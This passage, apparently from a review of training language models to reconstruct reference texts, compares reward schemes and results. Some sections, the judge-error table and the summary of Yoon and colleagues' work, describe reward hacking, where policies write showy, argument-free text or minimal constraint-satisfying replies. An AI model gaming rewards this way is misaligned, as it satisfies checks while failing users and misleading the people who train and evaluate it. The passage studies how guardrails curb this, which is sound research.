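Wen and colleagues warn against concluding that these bit counts must fall much further before a model can have good ideas of its own. A model can write an excellent paragraph even if it would need hundreds of bits of help to reproduce a particular paragraph by someone else. The count is high because the model could have proposed so many other things, and it doesn't measure how good those are. The evaluation also doesn't test which ideas would work.

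The same caution applies to GIANTS, because its two source papers hint strongly at the published insight but still leave room for many others. Two researchers who read the same pair of papers would often come up with different insights. Similarity scores therefore can't show whether a policy's ideas are worse than the published ones or are getting closer to them in quality. To find that out, someone would have to judge both sets of ideas on their merits or carry them out.

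### Everyday requests

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied reconstruction to the kinds of requests people send to chatbots. Their method, RLVRR, gives reward only for matching selected features of a reference answer. The reference answers were written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so any ceiling would be that model's ability.

GPT-4o-mini lists the key points an answer should cover and picks short keywords for each from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. For each key point, a program finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the reference and the policy's answer, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the longer of the two keyword lists. Other short programs compute a style score by checking features such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of this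 style score and the content score from the keyword matching.

If the keywords for one point in the library essay are "heated room", "all day" and "waiting room", an ending that uses all three in this order scores 1 for that point. An ending that mentions the waiting room first scores 2/3, because only two keywords are still in the right order. An ending that goes through all three twice scores 3/6. The lease argument contains none of them, so its content score is zero.

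The division discourages padding. When Jiang and colleagues replaced this score with a simple count of keywords, the policy wrote very long answers that included as many keywords as possible. Its average across five open-ended benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

Training with the full reward on 10,000 examples raised a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 9.6 to 31.1. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples reached 26.7, a likelihood reward reached 27.5, and a reward model trained on preference data reached 28.8. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples reached 30.5. The full reward's advantage over this last result was only 0.6 points, and 1.3 points for a seven-billion-parameter model, though Jiang and colleagues call it substantial. The more useful result is probably that the full reward needed only a tenth of the data.

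The policy did not give one stock answer to each request, though a similarity reward might encourage that. Five answers to the same request overlapped in wording about as much as those of Qwen's own instruction-trained model. This test would not detect answers that make the same point in different words.

The main results compare RLVRR with other ways of training the same models. They don't include a score for GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the references, so they don't show how close the trained models came to it.

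### Whether the gains carry over

If reconstruction teaches a skill and not just a manner of writing, the model should also improve on tasks it was not trained on. The GIANTS model was trained only on language-processing papers, yet its similarity scores rose in all 15 of the other subject groups. On the full test set, scores rose from 4.82 to 6.14 in physics and from 5.17 to 6.65 in quantitative biology, compared with 4.50 to 5.50 in language processing. The smallest gain was in economics, from 4.66 to 5.47.

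Surprisingly, the gain was larger in most other fields than in the one the model had trained on. The model may have learned a general way to combine two papers. It may also have learned the form of the references, which would help equally in every field because the same Gemini models wrote all the references. The citation judge preferred the trained model's insights, which favours the first explanation, but both probably contributed.

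RARO's results on mathematics measure skill more directly, because a program can check the answers, although the policy trained without that check. The seven-billion-parameter model improved by 13.3 percentage points, about three fifths of the 22-point gain from training with a true verifier. But when a problem has one right answer, matching the expert's answer is the same as being correct. The critic was given the expert's answer alongside the policy's, so reconstruction here was close to an outcome reward.

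Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. RARO raised the share of puzzles solved by a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 2.0% to 54.4%. Training with a true verifier raised it to 57.7%, fine-tuning on the same references to 40.7%, and a likelihood reward to only 2.2%, perhaps because the starting model was too weak to write helpful notes.

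The RARO model learned to search for solutions by trial and error. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried one combination after another, labeled each result too high or too low, and on its twentieth attempt found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) = 24. The fine-tuned model did not search, and its accuracy stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token limit, while RARO's rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096.

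A reward for resembling expert answers can therefore lead a policy to a working method that direct imitation of those answers doesn't teach. This is evidence against the view that reconstruction can only pass on an author's style, but it doesn't show that the policy gained a skill beyond the author's. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown references, and the researchers discarded every puzzle it failed to solve, so the references were always correct, while the policy was correct only a little more than half the time. The starting model may also have learned trial and error in pretraining, in which case RARO only taught the model when to use it.

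The evidence from RLVRR is weaker. Training on open-ended requests alone raised the three-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 46.1 to 49.8, compared with 51.9 for training on mathematics with a verifier. Jiang and colleagues trained a control version with random rewards. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, the control rose from 54.0 to 59.7, almost as far as the RLVRR version at 60.6, so most of the gain evidently did not come from the content of the reward. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the control got slightly worse while the RLVRR version rose from 75.6 to 85.7, so some of the transfer seems to depend on the references.

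### How far the policies were from a ceiling

No policy that was compared with its human references matched them. Readers almost always chose the real chapters, GPT-5 chose the published poem three times out of four, and the human short stories did slightly better than the model's. The policies were still below the proposed ceiling on output quality, so these results can't show whether it exists.

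All of these policies were small, with at most nine billion parameters, and they started out writing worse than their references. When a policy writes worse than its references, becoming more like them largely means becoming better, so both critics and defenders of reconstruction would expect it to improve. They disagree about whether reconstruction would improve a policy that already writes at least as well as its references.

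Some models may already write better stories than the human-written ones they would be trained to reconstruct. In the ratings by Rajendhran and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 1574, well above the human stories at 1464, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same as them at 1468. The judge was a language model, and its ratings may differ from those of skilled readers, who strongly preferred human passages to those of older chatbots in experiments by Chakrabarty and colleagues. If the ratings are roughly right, training a model of that strength to reconstruct the anthology stories, with no other reward, would test the ceiling directly. The ceiling argument predicts that the model's stories would get worse.

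The quality of the references may matter even for a weak policy. When Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3 70B instead of the more capable GPT-4o-mini to write the references, the trained policy's average score on open-ended requests was 28.9 instead of 31.1. Llama also chose the keywords and wrote the style checks in that run, so weaker references may explain only part of the difference.

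## Adding other rewards to go beyond the reference texts

The third reply is to concede that a reconstruction reward is highest for the author's text and to add a second reward that is highest for a different text. Trainers can use the two rewards in sequence, add their scores, use one score to limit the other, or have the judge use the reference as evidence about something the judge can check. All four methods can train a policy to write better than its references. How much better depends mostly on the quality of the second reward, and nobody has a very good one for essays.

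### Learning from Go players, then from winning

The best-known example of training in sequence is AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. David Silver's team at DeepMind, who described the program in *Nature* that year, first trained a network on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. Then they had it play against earlier versions of itself and rewarded it only for winning. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only to predict human moves.

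The first stage was plain imitation, so the ceiling argument applies to it. The second stage used an outcome reward, because the rules of Go determine the winner regardless of what a human would have played.

In 2017 the team trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It began with random moves, learned only by playing itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. For comparison, the team also trained a network on human games. Predicting experts more accurately was no longer a way to get better at Go, since this network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed its play within a day of training.

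This history supports critics as much as defenders, since the program that skipped training on human games ended up stronger. But Go is unusually easy to learn from outcome rewards, because even a game between two players who move at random ends with a winner, so the reward is useful from the start of training. A language model that wrote random tokens would practically never produce a correct proof, so it would have practically no reward to learn from.

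Earlier training can greatly increase the share of questions that give a policy a correct answer to learn from. Suppose a trainer samples eight answers to each question and rewards the correct ones. If the policy is right once in a thousand attempts, only about 0.8% of questions will get at least one correct answer. If earlier training has raised its accuracy to 5%, about 34% will.

### How much of the head start lasts

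Three methods from 2025 train language models on reconstruction before outcome training. Their developers measured the models after each stage, so the results show how much of the early lead remained.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) hid single tokens in competition mathematics solutions. Their method, RPT, has the policy write notes and then name the next token, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They used a small model to find the positions where the next token was hard to guess. On the hardest ones, the starting model was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly but only 1.4% when it wrote notes first. After training, it was right 23.8% of the time with notes.

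Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used a likelihood reward instead. The policy writes notes c before the next token x, and the notes earn

r(c) = log p(x | text, c) − log p̄(x | text)

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without notes. The reward is positive when the notes make the real token more probable than this copy does. The update changes the model only through the tokens of its notes, so the method contains no direct fine-tuning on the author's words.

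The third method, RLPT, is closest to the library example. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) had the policy supply the next sentence of a text, or a sentence missing from the middle, and a judge checked whether its meaning matched the original. At first the prediction had to match exactly one sentence, which worked badly because one sentence might hold a single formula and another the solution to a whole subproblem. In the final version, the prediction only has to match the beginning of what the author wrote next.

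The table gives each model's lead, in percentage points, over the same model without the reconstruction stage. In every case, the later training ended with an outcome reward. For RLP, it also included fine-tuning. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.

| Method and test | Lead before later training | Lead after later training |
|---|---|---|
| RPT, 14 billion parameters, questions with checkable answers | 5.1 | 5.6 |
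| RLP, 1.7 billion parameters, mathematics and science | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| RLP, 12 billion parameters, mathematics and science | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| RLPT, 4 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| RLPT, 4 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 5.3 | 1.3 |

In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' results, the lead from RLP shrinks with later training, although they write that the gains "compound". Both models improve, but the one without RLP makes up most of the 18.5-point difference. On one summary measure for the larger model, science questions averaged over four runs, the version without RLP finished ahead, by 66.9 to 64.8. Much of the original lead probably came from things that any decent later training would have taught, such as how to set out an answer.

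RLPT shows the overlap more directly. On AIME 2024, the policy scored 27.2% with reconstruction training alone, 27.6% with outcome training alone, and 29.9% with both, so the two kinds of training seem to have taught much the same thing. The reconstruction data included some selected mathematics questions with answers, which would increase the overlap. When the model had eight attempts at each problem, more of the lead from reconstruction remained after outcome training. It fell from 5.0 to 3.7 points on AIME 2024 and rose from 1.4 to 2.0 on AIME 2025. Reconstruction may have left the policy with a wider range of approaches to try.

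Only RPT kept its whole lead, which was 5.6 points on a 200-question test, or about 11 questions. Dong and colleagues also started from a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from its own reasoning model, so their model had indirectly learned from outcome rewards before RPT began.

*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) describes this family of methods as an effective warm-up for later reinforcement learning, which seems about right. Other experiments suggest that the starting point for reinforcement learning matters. In a controlled comparison with fixed compute, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that adding a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike the training data.

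The best kind of starting point is less clear. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better from a model whose predictions were concentrated on a few tokens than from one that spread them widely. But in 2016, Silver's team found that AlphaGo's search worked better with moves suggested by the network trained to predict human moves than with moves from the stronger self-trained network, presumably because people consider a greater variety of promising moves.

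Later work has extended reconstruction to other kinds of model, still with the real text as the target. *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained models that repeat an internal computation instead of writing notes, and rewarded each repetition for making the real next token more probable. A model with 2.6 billion parameters improved from 81.8% to 85.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models that compress their input into a fixed-size memory, and rewarded continuations of several tokens for resembling the real text in the model's internal representation. One such model answered questions about long documents 8.5% better, in relative terms, than after the same stage of ordinary training.

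In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a judge scores the original continuation, a rewritten version of it and the policy's own attempts on the same scale. The original or the rewrite may win early on, when the policy's attempts are likely to be poor, but a later attempt earns more than the author's text if the judge scores it higher. The lease argument could therefore beat the heated-room ending, provided the judge recognized it as better, so the limit now comes from the judge.

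### Adding the two scores

A trainer can also use both rewards at once. In the example with four endings, let each ending earn its average similarity to what authors write, plus λ times its quality divided by 10, where λ is a weight the trainer chooses:

total = average similarity + λ · quality / 10

B has the highest total when λ is zero, as before, and keeps it until λ reaches about 0.97. C then has the highest total until λ reaches 1.2, and D has it above that. With λ at 1.1, for example, B totals 1.38, C 1.42 and D 1.41. The author's text no longer determines the highest total on its own, and a large enough λ makes the ending that no author writes the best choice.

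The trainer needs the similarity term only because judges make mistakes when they score quality. Suppose the judge underrates D, giving it 8, and gives 10 to another ending, E, which is showy but has no argument. A careful reader would give E a 2. E has a similarity of only 0.05 to anything authors write.

| Ending | Average similarity | Actual quality | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 5 | 5 |
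| B | 0.72 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0.43 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 0.31 | 10 | 8 |
| E | 0.05 | 2 | 10 |

A policy trained on the judge's ratings alone would learn to write E, which is reward hacking. Under the summed reward, E scores highest only when λ is above 3.8. When λ is between 0.97 and 3.8, the highest-scoring ending is C, the best that any author writes. So the similarity term keeps the policy from exploiting the judge's worst mistake over a wide range of weights.

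It also prevents D from winning at any weight, because C now has both a higher similarity and a higher rating than D. A similarity score measures distance from human writing, and D and E are both far from it, so the term discourages both originality and reward hacking.

If the judge were more accurate and rated D at 9.5, D would win for any λ between 2.4 and 5.2. But the trainer would have to know roughly how wrong the judge is to choose a λ in that range, and the same λ has to work for thousands of openings that each have a different range.

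### Using closeness as a guardrail

Summing the rewards means that an ending earns more for being closer to the reference text, even when it is already very similar. The trainer could instead set a minimum similarity and rank the endings that meet it by the judge's rating.

Suppose an ending earns its rating if its similarity to the hidden ending is at least 0.15, and nothing otherwise. With the flawed ratings above, D and B always qualify, averaging 8 and 6. C fails whenever the author wrote A, which is half the time, so it averages 4.5. E never qualifies. D wins even though the judge underrates it. With a minimum of 0.25, however, D also fails whenever the author wrote A, so it averages 4 and B wins. A guardrail can therefore favor an original ending that would lose if the rewards were summed, but only if the trainer sets the minimum low enough.

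Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail of this kind in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, though theirs measures closeness to the starting model and uses no human reference. Their tasks combine a request with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers in the answer. Given only the request in that example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a capable 2026 model, wrote a full explanation that judges rated 9.33 out of 10. With the constraint added, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4.", which met the constraint but scored 2.00.

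Training on the constraint check alone encourages this behaviour. To counter it, Yoon and colleagues had the starting model answer each request twice before training, once with the constraints and once without. They measured how probable the starting model considered each answer as a reply to the request alone. The value for the answer written with the constraints is the lower bound, and the value for the other answer is the upper bound. During training, an answer that meets at least one constraint gets a small bonus if its probability falls between the bounds. If its probability is below the lower bound, the answer keeps its reward for the constraints but gets no bonus. If its probability is above the upper bound, the answer gets no reward.

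They tried several versions on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, with another model rating the quality of the answers.

| Reward | Constraints met | Answer quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| Constraint check only | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Check plus a bonus that rises with probability | 36.8% | 1.91 |
| Check plus a bonus within both bounds | 28.8% | 4.01 |
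| Same, without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 |
| Same, without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 |

Without the lower bound, the policy went back to ignoring the request, and its answers shrank from an average of 485 tokens to 106. Without the upper bound, it could increase its reward by writing text that was easy to predict. The simple sum in the third row made this much worse. Answers grew to 1,677 tokens, mostly repetition, because a phrase already repeated several times is very likely to appear again.

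The full guardrail kept quality steady but gave up about two thirds of the improvement in meeting constraints. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much one values answers that meet the constraints but are otherwise poor, such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4."

The upper bound is probably the most useful idea here for reconstruction. A trainer could stop rewarding similarity beyond some point, so that an ending gains nothing by matching the author's more closely. The lower bound also penalizes unusual answers fairly lightly. An answer to which the starting model assigns a low probability loses the 0.1 bonus but can still earn up to 1 for meeting the constraints.

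### Using the reference as evidence

In the captioning method by Lu and colleagues, the judge uses the reference to decide what to check, then checks each item against the picture. If the policy's caption leaves out something the reference mentions, the judge counts the omission only if the picture shows the missing detail. If the two captions contradict each other, the judge marks the policy down only if the picture shows that the policy's caption is wrong.

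To see why this moves the peak, suppose a picture contains ten facts and the reference mentions three of them, chosen at random. The policy writes its caption without seeing the reference. If it states c correct facts, the probability that these include all three is

(c/10) · ((c − 1)/9) · ((c − 2)/8)

A caption with three correct facts passes with a probability of only 0.008, because they must be the same three the judge checks. A caption with six passes with a probability of 0.167, and one with all ten always passes. The policy has no access to the judge's choice of facts, so its best strategy is to state everything the picture shows. A strict similarity reward would penalize the same ten-fact caption for its seven extra facts.

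Similarly, the judge catches a false statement only if it concerns something the reference mentions. One false statement goes uncaught with probability 0.7 and two with probability 0.47, so the policy does best by making none. A longer reference makes the test stricter without changing which caption does best. With five facts in the reference, a six-fact caption passes with probability 0.024, but a complete one still always passes.

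The formula is an idealization, since the actual reward is a weighted sum of the judge's marks for correctness, completeness and text quality.

The derivation also depends on the reference being a random sample of the facts, which is doubtful here because the untrained policy wrote the references. Suppose this model never mentions shadows or reflections, and these account for two of the ten facts. Every reference then draws on the other eight. A policy that states those eight will always pass, and the references provide no incentive to add the last two. Human writers also consistently miss some facts, but if a trainer used many writers, they would at least miss different ones.

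The results were still good. After a first round of training, Lu and colleagues had the improved model write new references and trained the original model again on those. Its average on the CapMAS benchmark reached 83.53, up from 77.91 before training and above the 81.36 of GPT-5.4, a much more general model from OpenAI. Human annotators checked captions of 500 images and confirmed 494 factual errors in the trained model's captions and 996 in GPT-5.4's. They also confirmed about half as many omissions in the trained model's captions as in GPT-5.4's, which is less impressive because the trained model's captions were four times as long.

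This was more than selecting the best of what the model could already write. When the researchers fine-tuned the starting model on the best of eight of its own captions, as scored by the same reward, its average fell slightly to 77.65.

The experiments suggest that most of the improvement came from the reference, although in theory the picture is what lets the policy go beyond it. When the judge had only the reference, the policy improved almost as much on CapMAS as it did with both. When the judge had only the picture, the average was again 77.65, slightly below the untrained model's. The picture mattered more on a second benchmark, DecapBench, where the average was 73.32 with both, 71.66 without the picture and 69.52 without the reference. A judge with no reference to compare a long caption to may miss most of what is wrong with it. So even a reference by a writer no better than the policy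 can be useful, if the judge treats it as a list of things to look for.

### Which reward deserves the credit

A critic can accept all these results and still say that any improvement over the reference texts comes from the added reward. AlphaGo surpassed human players because its developers rewarded winning. In the essay example, D gets the highest total reward only when the quality term outweighs the similarity term. On this view, the ceiling argument still holds for reconstruction alone, and defenders have only shown that a different method works.

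The critic is right about the rewards themselves, since adding a second reward doesn't change where the first one peaks. But reconstruction may still be needed, because an outcome reward can only reinforce successes the policy already has occasionally, and reconstruction can make them more frequent. The captioning policy gained nothing on CapMAS from a judge that had the picture but no reference. GIANTS and RARO, two of the methods tested on open-ended tasks, improved weak policies a good deal without an outcome reward, so they could provide a starting point for training with one.

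The leads of RLP and RLPT shrank, so it is unclear how much this starting skill matters in the end. All three 2025 comparisons gave both models the same amount of later training. If training continued until neither model improved, the lead might vanish, which would mean that reconstruction only saves time. If some of the lead remained, the policy would have learned something from reconstruction that it could not learn from the outcome reward.

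Starting from human text doesn't hold an AI system at the human level for good. In 2026, systems that began as predictors of human text found mathematical proofs that no human had written. "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

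We can't tell from the count which part of the training was responsible. Mathematics is well suited to outcome rewards because computers can check proofs, and the systems also used far more computation than earlier ones. Sutton says that expert fine-tuning and next-word prediction can't generate new knowledge. He could accept every one of these proofs and attribute them to the rewards that came afterwards.

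### Essays have no picture

The captioning method works because the judge can consult something besides the reference, and this is also possible for parts of an essay. In the library case, the trainer could give the judge the council's lease and accounts. If a policy wrote the lease argument, the judge could confirm that the rent is due for nine more years and makes up most of the promised saving. The judge could also treat the author's heated-room ending as a point that a good answer should consider, and check the opening hours of other public buildings in town.

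The judge could not look up in any document whether losing the heated room matters more than the money. Philosophy depends even more on such questions. If the policy writes an essay on whether people can be responsible for actions they could not have avoided, a judge can use other philosophers' essays to find objections the essay should answer, and can check whether its conclusion follows from its premises. But philosophers disagree about the premises, and there is no record to check them against.

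A reference by itself also can't show that another answer is better than it. A judge that has only the heated-room ending can tell from it that the lease argument is different, but not whether it is better. If the judge recognizes the improvement anyway, it is using its own judgement, and the policy can then improve only as far as that judgement is sound.

A trainer might base an outcome reward on the essay's effect on readers, for example by counting how many councillors change their vote. This would be slow and expensive, and it would reward persuasive endings whether or not their arguments were good, so a showy ending like E might do very well.
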